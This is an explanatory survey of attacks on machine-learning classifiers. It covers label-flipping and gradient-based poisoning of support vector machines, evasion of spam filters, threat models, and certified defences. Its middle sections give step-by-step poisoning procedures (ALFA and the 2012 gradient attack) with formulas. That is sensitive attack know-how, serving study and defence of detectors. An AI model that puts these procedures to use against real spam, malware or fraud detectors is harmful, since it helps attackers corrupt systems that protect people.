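# Can machine learning be made secure? The evidence from attacks on support vector machines and feature selection

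## The learners, the two kinds of attack and the question asked in 2006

Machine learning is a way of building a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, an engineer collects thousands of emails, marks each as spam or legitimate, and runs a procedure that works out a rule for telling them apart. Designers of spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors adopted machine learning because the older method, matching inputs against a list of known signatures, misses attacks that differ slightly from those on the list. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes this history and names support vector machines among the most successful techniques in such systems.

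In security, unlike most other uses of machine learning, an opponent loses money when the program works. A spammer, for example, can respond to a filter in two ways. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the learning procedure arrives at a worse rule, or at one that suits the attacker. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the rule unchanged and alters the message until it gets through. Adversarial machine learning is the study of both kinds of attack.

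Much of the early evidence concerns two tools, support vector machines and feature selection. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) showed that a few crafted training examples can corrupt a support vector machine. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015) that poisoning can make the choice of features nearly random. In their simplest form, both tools are linear and can be described in a few lines of arithmetic.

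### How a linear classifier scores an example

A program cannot use an email until someone has turned it into numbers. For a spam filter a common choice is one number per word in a dictionary: 1 if the word appears in the message, 0 if it does not. Each such measured property is a feature, and an email with m features becomes a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ). A linear classifier stores one weight for each feature and one constant, b, and computes a score:

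f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

A positive score means spam, and a negative one means legitimate. For example, a filter might have weights of 2 for "free", 1.5 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda", with b = −1. An advertisement containing "free" and "winner" scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it. In a simple evasion attack, the spammer adds "meeting", which lowers the score to 0.5, and then "agenda", which lowers it to −0.5, so the filter lets the advertisement through.

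With two features, every email is a point on a sheet of paper, and the points with a score of zero form a straight line that divides the sheet. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space. The weights fix its direction and b fixes its position. Training uses the examples to choose the weights and b.

### The support vector machine

When a line can separate the two classes, many lines can. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side. Real data can rarely be separated this cleanly, and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) presented a version that tolerates errors. Finding the line with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so this version penalizes the size of each margin violation instead of counting violations.

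In the form now usual, the charge is the hinge loss. Write y = +1 for a spam example and y = −1 for a legitimate one. The hinge loss of an example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). A spam message with a score of 2.5 costs nothing. One with a score of 0.5 is on the correct side but inside the strip, and costs 0.5. One with a score of −0.5 costs 1.5. Training then solves:

minimise ½(w₁² + … + wₘ²) + C × (sum of the hinge losses over all training examples)

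The strip extends 1/‖w‖ to each side of the line, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so small weights mean a wide margin. The engineer sets the constant C, which determines how heavily each violation is penalised. A large C makes the line follow the training examples closely, while a small C favours a wide margin but allows more violations.

The SVM's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Every example safely beyond the strip has αᵢ = 0, so deleting it would not move the line. The line depends only on the examples at the edge of the strip, inside it, or on the wrong side, so a poisoning attacker who can add points there can move it. The cap at C only partly limits what a single example contributes, because the contribution also grows with the example's feature values. SVMs can also draw curved boundaries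 by replacing the products between examples with a kernel function, which is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space.

### Weights of exactly zero

Feature selection means keeping a small subset of the features and discarding the rest. In embedded feature selection the training itself makes the choice: the engineer fits a linear model and keeps the features with the largest weights in absolute value. The three methods that Xiao and colleagues attacked all solve one problem,

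minimise (1/n) × Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ × Ω(w)

where n is the number of training examples, Ω is a penalty on large weights and λ sets its strength. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation. The methods differ only in Ω:

- Ridge regression uses half the sum of squared weights, ½(w₁² + … + wₘ²).
- LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") uses the sum of absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₘ|.
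- The elastic net mixes them: ρ times the LASSO penalty plus (1 − ρ) times the ridge penalty, with ρ between 0 and 1.

A spam example with a score of 3 adds nothing to an SVM's hinge loss, but its squared loss is ½(3 − 1)² = 2, because the target score is exactly 1. With squared loss, every training example therefore influences the weights unless the model fits it perfectly, and the influence grows with the size of the error.

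Ideally the penalty would count the non-zero weights, but that problem is also intractable, and the sum of absolute values is the closest substitute that keeps it solvable. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) used a picture to explain why this substitute yields exact zeros. Each point on a plane represents a candidate pair of weights, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical. One pair fits the data best, and ellipses of equal loss surround it like contour lines. The penalty limits which pairs are permitted. For LASSO the limit is |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t, and the permitted pairs form a square with its corners on the axes. As the ellipses grow outwards, they often first touch the square at a corner, where one of the two weights is zero. The ridge limit, w₁² + w₂² ≤ t, gives a disc with no corners, so first contact exactly on an axis would be a coincidence.

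When the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero, while ridge divides every weight by a fixed factor. For example, if the best-fitting weights are 3 and 0.4, a LASSO step of 0.5 leaves 2.5 and 0, while a ridge factor of 1.5 leaves 2 and about 0.27.

Builders of detectors had practical reasons to want few features. A text filter needs a large dictionary, and a detector of malicious PDF files starts from the many kinds of objects and metadata in a PDF's internal structure. A model with so many features and a limited number of examples easily picks up patterns that appear in the training set only by chance. According to Xiao and colleagues, discarding most features tends to improve accuracy on new inputs, speeds up the program and makes its decisions easier to understand.

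Stability was part of the LASSO's appeal from the start. Tibshirani observed that small changes in the data can greatly change the features chosen by subset selection, and reported simulations in which the LASSO was as stable as ridge regression. Those simulations dealt with chance variation, which is a much milder test than changes chosen by an attacker. In a footnote on privacy, Xiao and colleagues describe feature selection algorithms as typically unstable.

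### The assumption an opponent breaks

All of these methods choose weights that do well on past examples, which helps with tomorrow's email only if it resembles yesterday's. Formally, this condition is called stationarity, and it means that training data and future data come from the same probability distribution. As Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, stationarity allows training to use the total loss on the training set in place of the error on future inputs, which cannot be computed. Cross-validation, the standard check in which an engineer sets aside part of the data and tests on it, relies on the same assumption, so a good test score is not evidence of security.

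Data sources also drift without an attacker, and learning methods that cope with gradual drift existed well before 2006. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argued that these methods do not solve the problem because they allow the source to change over time but not in response to the classifier. Spammers do respond to the classifier. If the filter comes to treat "cheap" as a sign of spam, they write "che4p" in the next batch. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, called learning under broken stationarity the crux of the problem.

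### Classification as a game, 2004

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial machine learning to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and complain that many later authors date the field from 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to images mislead deep neural networks. The 2004 paper treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and measuring features may also count against it. The adversary gains when a malicious input passes as innocent, and loses something for every feature it changes.

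The analysis covers one move by the spammer and one by the filter. The filter uses naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It estimates from the training data how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the evidence word by word. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of a successful delivery. Then, for each message that looks innocent, the filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer with this strategy would have produced it by disguising another message, and adds that to the evidence for spam.

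Dalvi and colleagues tested the scheme on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They let the spammer add up to 20 words per message. The results below are for the setting that penalizes blocking a legitimate email ten times as heavily as letting a spam through.

| Filter and attack | Spams missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
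| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms substituted | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms substituted | 164 | 1 |

The attack defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the recovery was almost complete, but it depends on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's parameters but believes that the filter is naive, and nobody has tampered with the training data. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds with spammers adding words, it never settled. Words that indicate legitimate email lose their value once spammers use them, so spammers drop them, and the words become valuable again. Dalvi and colleagues left support vector machines to future work.

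In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied what an attacker could find out by sending probes.

### The question and its three axes

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, asked whether adding machine learning to a system adds a weakness. Their running example was a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. They sorted attacks along three axes.

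Influence describes whether an attack changes the training data. A causative attack does, while an exploratory attack probes the finished classifier or analyses it offline. Later authors mostly call these "poisoning" and "evasion", although "exploratory" is slightly broader than "evasion" because it also covers probing for information.

Violation refers to the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets something malicious accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and its owner may switch it off.

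The paper treats specificity as a continuous scale from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate ones, where any success will do.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues worked through the combinations for a single spam filter that retrains on incoming mail:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to let one planned spam through | Train it to let through any one of several variants |
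| Causative, availability | Train it to block one particular legitimate message | Train it to block much of the normal mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Try many spams until one passes |
| Exploratory, availability | Swamp one person's inbox with replies to forged mail | Swamp inboxes across an organisation |

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer rearranges the words of a future advertisement into a harmless message. Because the filter ignores word order, training on that message makes the advertisement look harmless too. In a causative availability attack, the spammer sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block real correspondence. In an exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and the victim is overwhelmed by bounced messages and angry replies.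 Unlike the others, this attack barely involves the filter's learning, and Barreno and colleagues found few examples in the literature of such attacks on a learning component.

The 2006 paper also proposed defences, which it labelled speculative. One was regularisation, the kind of penalty used in the SVM and in LASSO. The paper argued that a penalty smooths the solution and makes it depend less on the exact data, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. It also noted that a learner that relies less on its data adapts less well to legitimate changes in that data.

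The paper's only mathematical result concerns a detector that draws a ball of fixed radius around the average of past traffic and raises an alarm for anything outside it. The detector retrains on everything it has accepted and never discards old data. An attacker who wants it to accept some distant point can place traffic just inside the edge of the ball, on the side facing that point, so that each retraining moves the centre closer. If the detector starts with N legitimate examples, moving the ball by D times its radius takes at least N(eᴰ − 1) attack points, where e ≈ 2.718. With 1,000 legitimate examples, that is about 1,720 points for one radius and 6,390 for two. The number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, even though the attacker controls all the new data, because the detector keeps all its old data. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*,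 pointed out that keeping all this data also makes the detector ever slower to follow normal changes in traffic.

### Describing an attacker

A result such as "the filter fails under attack" means little unless the reader knows how strong the attacker was. Over the following decade, researchers settled on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

The attacker's goal combines the 2006 axes of violation and specificity. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the system's answers to learn about the people whose data went into it.

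Attackers are classified by how much they know about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and sometimes the trained weights. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of these. In the usual version of limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data, so they collect substitute data from a similar source, train a copy of the system and prepare the attack on the copy. Biggio and Roli add a "zero-knowledge" attacker who can only send queries, but they consider the name misleading because even this attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what kind of data it uses.

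Attackers seldom have perfect knowledge, but researchers assume they do in order to study the worst case. An attacker who knows less should do no more damage. Huang and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. But they warn that assuming an attacker knows everything may make the analysis too pessimistic.

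Capability is the part most specific to the application. Huang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who inserts a limited number of examples of any kind from one who can alter all the data, but only slightly. A spammer is the first kind. As an example of the second, they cite their own attack on a detector of abnormal network traffic. An attacker who could observe only one entry point added enough traffic to raise average volumes by 10% during training, and the share of later attacks the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

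Another limit is that an outsider can get email into a filter's training set but usually cannot decide how the recipient will label it. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate but easier to get them to mark a strange-looking message as spam, so they used strange-looking messages to attack a real spam filter. Xiao and colleagues name settings where the attacker has more control, such as collaborative filtering, where a provider retrains on labels from its users and an attacker can open an account to submit them. In evasion, the main limit is that the altered object must still do its job, so disguised malware has to run.

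Writing down these parts turns an attack into an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the changes that best serve the attacker's goal, given what the attacker knows and is able to change. A computer can then search for the attack, so the experimenter no longer has to devise it by hand.

### Three meanings of "secure"

The 2006 question has no single answer because "secure" can mean at least three things.

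The most demanding meaning of "secure" is that no attack works. The web page *Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning*, which describes Huang Xiao's research at the Technical University of Munich, gives a similar ultimate goal of highly robust learning algorithms, even when the adversary has perfect knowledge. For poisoning, complete security is impossible in general. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Michael Kearns and Ming Li published in 1993, which shows that if an attacker controls a share β of the training examples, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate of ε unless β is below ε/(1 + ε). To guarantee 1% error, the attacker's share must be below about 0.99%. Evasion has a similar limit, because a spammer who may change everything can send an ordinary personal letter, which the filter ought to let through.

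A more modest meaning is that the damage stays within a stated bound under a stated threat model. The result about the moving ball is of this type. So is any certificate, which is a proof that a given attack cannot change a prediction or an error rate by more than a given amount. Unlike testing, such a bound covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that measuring a learner against one particular attack would lead to an arms race, as adversaries turned to attacks missing from the evaluation. However, the proof does not cover an attacker who exceeds the threat model, and achieving a tight bound may reduce accuracy. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues expected defences to make algorithms less effective on average in return for robustness in the worst case.

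"Secure" may also mean that an attack costs the attacker more than it gains. The 2004 game uses this definition, since the spammer gives up once disguising a message costs more than its delivery is worth. Lowd and Meek made the cost explicit by assigning each feature a cost per unit of change and summing over all the changes. By this definition, a filter can be secure even if it can be evaded, provided that evasion costs enough. Biggio and colleagues defend simulating attacks before deployment on similar grounds, since it should force adversaries to spend more time, skill and resources on finding the next weakness.

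The defender has to guess the attacker's costs, and can seldom tell afterwards whether the guess was right. In 2006 and 2007 spammers sent huge volumes of mail with the text hidden inside images, which text filters could not read. Researchers responded with classifiers that analysed the images themselves, and the volume of image spam later fell. Biggio and colleagues leave the cause open. The new classifiers may have contributed, but image spam also took longer to generate than text spam and needed more bandwidth to send.

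## Poisoning support vector machines, 2011 to 2012

The difficulty of a poisoning attack depends mostly on how much of the training data the attacker must control. Before 2011, researchers had studied this mainly for simple anomaly detectors such as the moving ball. Two groups then turned to support vector machines. One was Battista Biggio in Cagliari, with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov in Tübingen. The other was Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert at the Technical University of Munich.

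Both groups came to treat poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels:

- **Outer level:** among the permitted changes to the training data, the attacker looks for those that maximise the trained classifier's loss on fresh examples.
- **Inner level:** the classifier is whatever training produces from the changed data.

To judge a change, the attacker must therefore work out how it would affect training. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out that even the simplest linear problems of this form are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The early attacks use different methods to find a good answer rather than the best one.

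### Changing labels alone

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels of the training emails or files. The attacker doesn't have to craft any examples, but needs some access to the labelling, for example through a crowdsourcing platform where strangers label data for pay. Flipping a label reverses the sign of yᵢ in the formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so the example now shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

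Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study of attacks that flip training labels, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. They used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip and, as a defence, proposed a simple correction to the matrix of kernel values that the SVM trains on.

A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set out the two-level problem for label flips. Each flip has a cost, and the attacker looks for the set of flips that does the most damage within a fixed budget. Choosing flips one at a time based on the current classifier works badly, because each flip can change the classifier. Trying every combination is impractical, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The group stopped an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

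They replaced the problem with an easier one. The attacker looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits very badly but the retrained classifier fits well. If training ends up fitting those labels, it must have moved far from the original rule. The resulting algorithm, ALFA, works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data and record the hinge loss of every example, both with its true label and with the opposite label.
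2. Put both versions of each example into one enlarged set, and give each pair two weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
3. Choose the weights that favour versions with a high loss under the original SVM and a low loss under the current one, within the budget.
4. Train a new SVM on the weighted examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.
6. Flip the labels whose opposite versions have the largest weights, until the budget runs out.

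With 300 training examples this took about three seconds. In a test on artificial data with 100 training examples, ALFA flipped 20 labels. The error of an SVM with an RBF kernel, which draws curved boundaries, rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error. Much earlier work on noisy labels had assumed random mistakes, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of an attacker who chooses which labels to change.

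The group then ran ALFA on ten real data sets and measured the share of labels an attacker must flip to push the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They compared ALFA with random flips and with a "furthest-first" rule that flips the labels of the examples deepest inside their own class. The results below are for four of the data sets, with 200 training examples.

| Data set | Kernel | Random flips | Furthest-first | ALFA |
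|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | linear | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| dna | RBF | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| gisette | linear | 47.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| gisette | RBF | 38.7% | 28.4% | 17.8% |
| satimage | linear | 45.4% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| satimage | RBF | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| covtype | linear | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| covtype | RBF | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The covtype figures mean little, because the RBF classifier trained on 100 examples reached 50% error after random flips of only 2.5% of the labels, so it cannot have been much better than guessing before the attack. Against the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets. Against the linear kernel, it needed fewer flips than every other method on only four, and the crude furthest-first rule did about as well, so an attacker apparently gains little from the optimisation when facing a linear SVM.

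Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute the RBF kernel's weakness to sparse data. The kernel maps the examples into a space of infinitely many dimensions, where each one has few neighbours to offset its influence. This would also explain why larger training sets helped. On gisette, the share of labels that had to be flipped against the RBF kernel rose from 14.1% with 100 examples to 19.3% with 300. The 2011 kernel correction worked against random label noise but still performed badly under ALFA.

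The two teams later worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2014), in which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues again stated the problem of finding the optimal attack and solved it with heuristics. Other researchers obtained similar results with other ways of flipping labels. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues report in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an attack by Paudice and colleagues multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on the Spambase email data and 2.8 on breast cancer records. The attacker knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm.

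### Moving one example to where it does most harm

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied an attacker who adds a new training example and chooses its features freely, whereas a label-flipping attacker can only relabel existing examples. This threat is realistic for the many detectors that collect their training data from the open internet. Operators of malware detectors gather samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Outsiders can contribute to such a collection but usually cannot edit it.

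The attacker in the paper knows the training data and the algorithm, and has a separate validation set of labelled examples. They fix the label y_c of the new example and search for the features x_c that do the most damage. For any example k, let gₖ = yₖf(xₖ) − 1, which is negative exactly when the example has a positive hinge loss. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, −gₖ) over the validation examples,

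where f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the new example. The attacker uses the hinge loss because the number of errors changes in jumps, and so gives no hint about which way to move. The validation set keeps the attack aimed at errors on new data, as opposed to errors on the training set.

L has many peaks and no simple formula, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov climb it by gradient ascent: they compute the direction in which L rises fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat. The difficulty is that moving x_c changes the trained SVM as well, and retraining for every possible direction would take far too long. They avoid this by using the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy. Each training example falls into one of three groups:

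- Reserve points lie safely beyond the margin. They have gᵢ > 0 and αᵢ = 0.
- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin. They have gᵢ = 0 and αᵢ between 0 and C.
- Error support vectors violate the margin. They have gᵢ < 0 and αᵢ = C.

In addition, Σ yᵢαᵢ = 0. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general test for whether a solution to a constrained optimisation problem is optimal.

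Now suppose that x_c moves by a tiny amount, small enough that no example changes group. The multipliers of the reserve points stay at 0 and those of the error support vectors stay at C. Only the constant b and the multipliers of the margin support vectors can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps those examples exactly on the margin. Write Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where K is the kernel, and write d for a small change. Differentiating the conditions gives:

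Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + yᵢ db + α_c dQᵢ_c = 0, for every margin support vector i

Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0

Both sums run over the margin support vectors. If there are s such vectors, the system has s + 1 linear equations in s + 1 unknowns, which a computer can solve directly. The solution predicts how the SVM will respond to the move without retraining.

For a validation example k, the change in gₖ is then

dgₖ = Σⱼ Qₖⱼ dαⱼ + yₖ db + α_c dQₖ_c.

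The last term is the direct effect of the attack point on the score of example k. The others are the indirect effect, as the margin support vectors readjust. Solving the equations and adding up over the validation examples with positive loss gives the gradient:

∇L = −α_c Σₖ (Mₖ ∇Q_sc + ∇Qₖ_c)

Here Q_sc holds the values of Q between the margin support vectors and the attack point. The row vector Mₖ depends only on the current SVM: Mₖ = −(1/ζ)(Qₖₛ(ζQₛₛ⁻¹ − vvᵀ) + yₖvᵀ), with v = Qₛₛ⁻¹yₛ and ζ = yₛᵀQₛₛ⁻¹yₛ. The 2012 paper, and Biggio and colleagues again in 2014, printed this formula without the leading minus sign, so anyone who implements it as printed will move the attack point in the direction that lowers the attacker's objective.

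In the gradient, the position of the attack point enters only through the derivative of the kernel, so switching to another kernel means changing one line:

| Kernel | K(xᵢ, x_c) | Derivative with respect to x_c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ · x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial of degree p | (xᵢ · x_c + R)ᵖ | p(xᵢ · x_c + R)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²) | 2γ K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) |

The 2012 attack produces an ordinary list of feature values. Earlier attacks on kernel methods produced a point in the higher-dimensional space behind the kernel, and an attacker has no practical way to find an input that maps to that point.

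The full procedure is short:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
3. Add this point to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set.
5. Move the point a small fixed distance along the gradient. If a feature leaves its permitted range, put it back on the boundary.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops rising appreciably.

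The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every example stays in its group. The starting point also matters because the gradient contains the factor α_c. If the attack point moves into the region where its label is clearly right, it becomes a reserve point, α_c drops to 0 and the attack stalls.

### The limit on one example's influence

Each example's multiplier αᵢ is at most C, but the example's contribution to the weights, αᵢyᵢxᵢ, can be as large as C times the length of xᵢ. A single example can therefore have unlimited influence on the weights if its feature values are unbounded.

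The effect appears in an SVM with one feature, no constant b, and C = 1. The clean data consist of ten positive examples at x = 1 and ten negative examples at x = −1. Training gives w = 1, which classifies all twenty correctly. The attacker then adds one negative example at x = p, where p > 0.

| Position p of the attacker's example | Multiplier of each clean example | Multiplier of the attacker's example | Weight w | Clean examples misclassified |
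|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.05 | – | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 19.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 20 of 20 |

At p = 10 the attack achieves nothing, because the clean examples' multipliers rise enough to cancel it. By p = 19.5 all of those multipliers have reached the cap. The twenty clean examples can contribute at most 20 to the weight, so an attack example at p = 25 outweighs them even with its own multiplier below the cap. The weight then changes sign, and every clean example is misclassified.

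If the system instead accepted only feature values between −1 and 1, the attacker would need 21 examples to reverse the sign, more than half of the training set. Bounding the features, or discarding examples that lie far from the rest, therefore prevents the crudest form of the attack. Many detectors use features that are naturally bounded. A pixel cannot be brighter than white, and a feature that records whether a word occurs is either 0 or 1. But when there are many features, an example can stay within every bound and still lie far from the rest. An image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, can have a length of up to 28 as a vector, while a handwritten digit on a black background is much shorter.

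The RBF kernel's values never exceed 1, so no example can add more than C to any score. This limits the effect of a distant point but does not make the SVM secure, since ALFA did its worst damage against SVMs with this kernel. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* attributes the risk instead to the SVM's reliance on a subset of the training examples.

Biggio and colleagues suggested changing the loss. The hinge loss keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a badly placed point can dominate the total. A bounded loss, such as the "ramp" loss, levels off. However, training is then no longer a convex problem, meaning one with a single valley whose bottom a computer can reliably find, so it takes more computation.

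### From 2–5% error to 15–20%

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov first checked that following the gradient leads to a damaging attack point. They drew 25 training examples per class from two overlapping round clouds in the plane, with 500 validation examples per class. With only two features, they could also compute the damage by brute force, placing the attack point at every position on a grid and retraining each time. With the linear kernel, the attack point moved to a corner of the box they had drawn around the data, as the arithmetic above would suggest, because the loss keeps growing with distance. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a peak in the loss inside the box, which also happened to be the position with the highest classification error.

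The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each linear SVM had C = 1 and trained on 100 images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the paper's example runs, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of that increase came from altering the added image, because the mislabelled image the attack started from did much less harm. The final attack images look like blends of two digits. The lower part of a 7 straightens towards a 1, and a 4 gains a rounded smudge that makes it resemble a 0.

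The result became the best-known figure from the paper, but Biggio and colleagues did not explain until 2014 that each single-image result was the best of five attempts from different starting points. When they averaged over many runs without restarts, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. Restarts are a fair tactic for an attacker who knows the training data, since they take only computing time. Even so, the average better represents a typical attack, and the results varied widely from run to run.

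The training sets were also tiny. One image in 101 is about 1% of the data, but it would be a far smaller share of a realistic training set. In the one-feature example, two thousand clean examples would force the attacker to place the extra point beyond 2,000 instead of beyond 20. Where features have bounds, the attacker has to add more points as the data grow. In the label-flipping experiments on linear SVMs, the share of flipped labels needed stayed roughly constant between 100 and 300 training examples, so the number of flips also grew with the data. It seems safer to read the 2012 result as "poisoning a few per cent of the data can multiply the error several times over" than as "one example can ruin an SVM".

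Biggio, Nelson and Laskov name further limits themselves. Their attacker chooses the label of the added example, which a spammer usually cannot do.

The attacker must also build a real object with the feature values the attack produces. This is trivial for images of digits, whose features are their pixels, but may be difficult or impossible for emails. The problem is still open in recent work. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and poisoned points making up 5% to 20% of the data. It allows points that correspond to no real object, and treats the resulting training loss as an upper bound on what an attack limited to real objects could reach.

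The assumption that the attacker knows the training data is also generous to the attacker. In both papers the group argued that substitute data would work, but did not test this for poisoning.

All of these assumptions favour the attacker, but the search method puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, and the group added multiple attack points one after another without optimising them together. A better search could do more damage with the same budget, so the 2012 figures are only a lower bound on the damage the attack can do.

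### Computing the worst case exactly, 2024 to 2026

Poisoning research has since spread to neural networks, systems that learn continuously and language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still lists the 2012 attack among the founding formulations. For SVMs, researchers have recently mostly tried to find the worst possible attack within assumed limits on the attacker. If that attack leaves a prediction unchanged, the defender has a certificate that no other attack within those limits can change it.

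The 2012 attack differentiates the KKT conditions to find a good direction. The key step in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) is to write the same conditions as constraints. Any set of multipliers that satisfies them is a trained SVM, so the two-level problem becomes a single search over both the attack and the resulting model. For attacks on features, the 2024 version relies on approximations and gives a bound that may be too cautious.

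Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues removed the approximations for label flips in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). The constraints contain products such as αᵢyᵢ, which are awkward to optimise over, but a few linear inequalities can capture each product exactly because each label is +1 or −1 and each multiplier lies between 0 and C. On/off variables record which group each example belongs to. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. This gave the first certificate against label flipping for SVMs with kernels. The researchers were mainly interested in neural networks, and they could extend the result to them because a very wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel.

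Exact answers take so much computation that the method handles only a few hundred labelled examples, roughly the size of the training sets in the 2012 experiments. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also reports that exact answers are feasible for moderate-sized problems but often not for larger ones.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Their attacker wants to change one decision, for example to get a particular loan approved, and knows only that the victim uses some linear classifier. They study the smallest number of training labels that must be flipped so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and makes the decision the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete,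 so an efficient general method for finding it is unlikely to exist.

They therefore compute an upper and a lower bound. To get the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier, and count how many of the original examples it misclassifies. To get the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the results. In one case, changing two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier label a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to just over 31% of the training labels.

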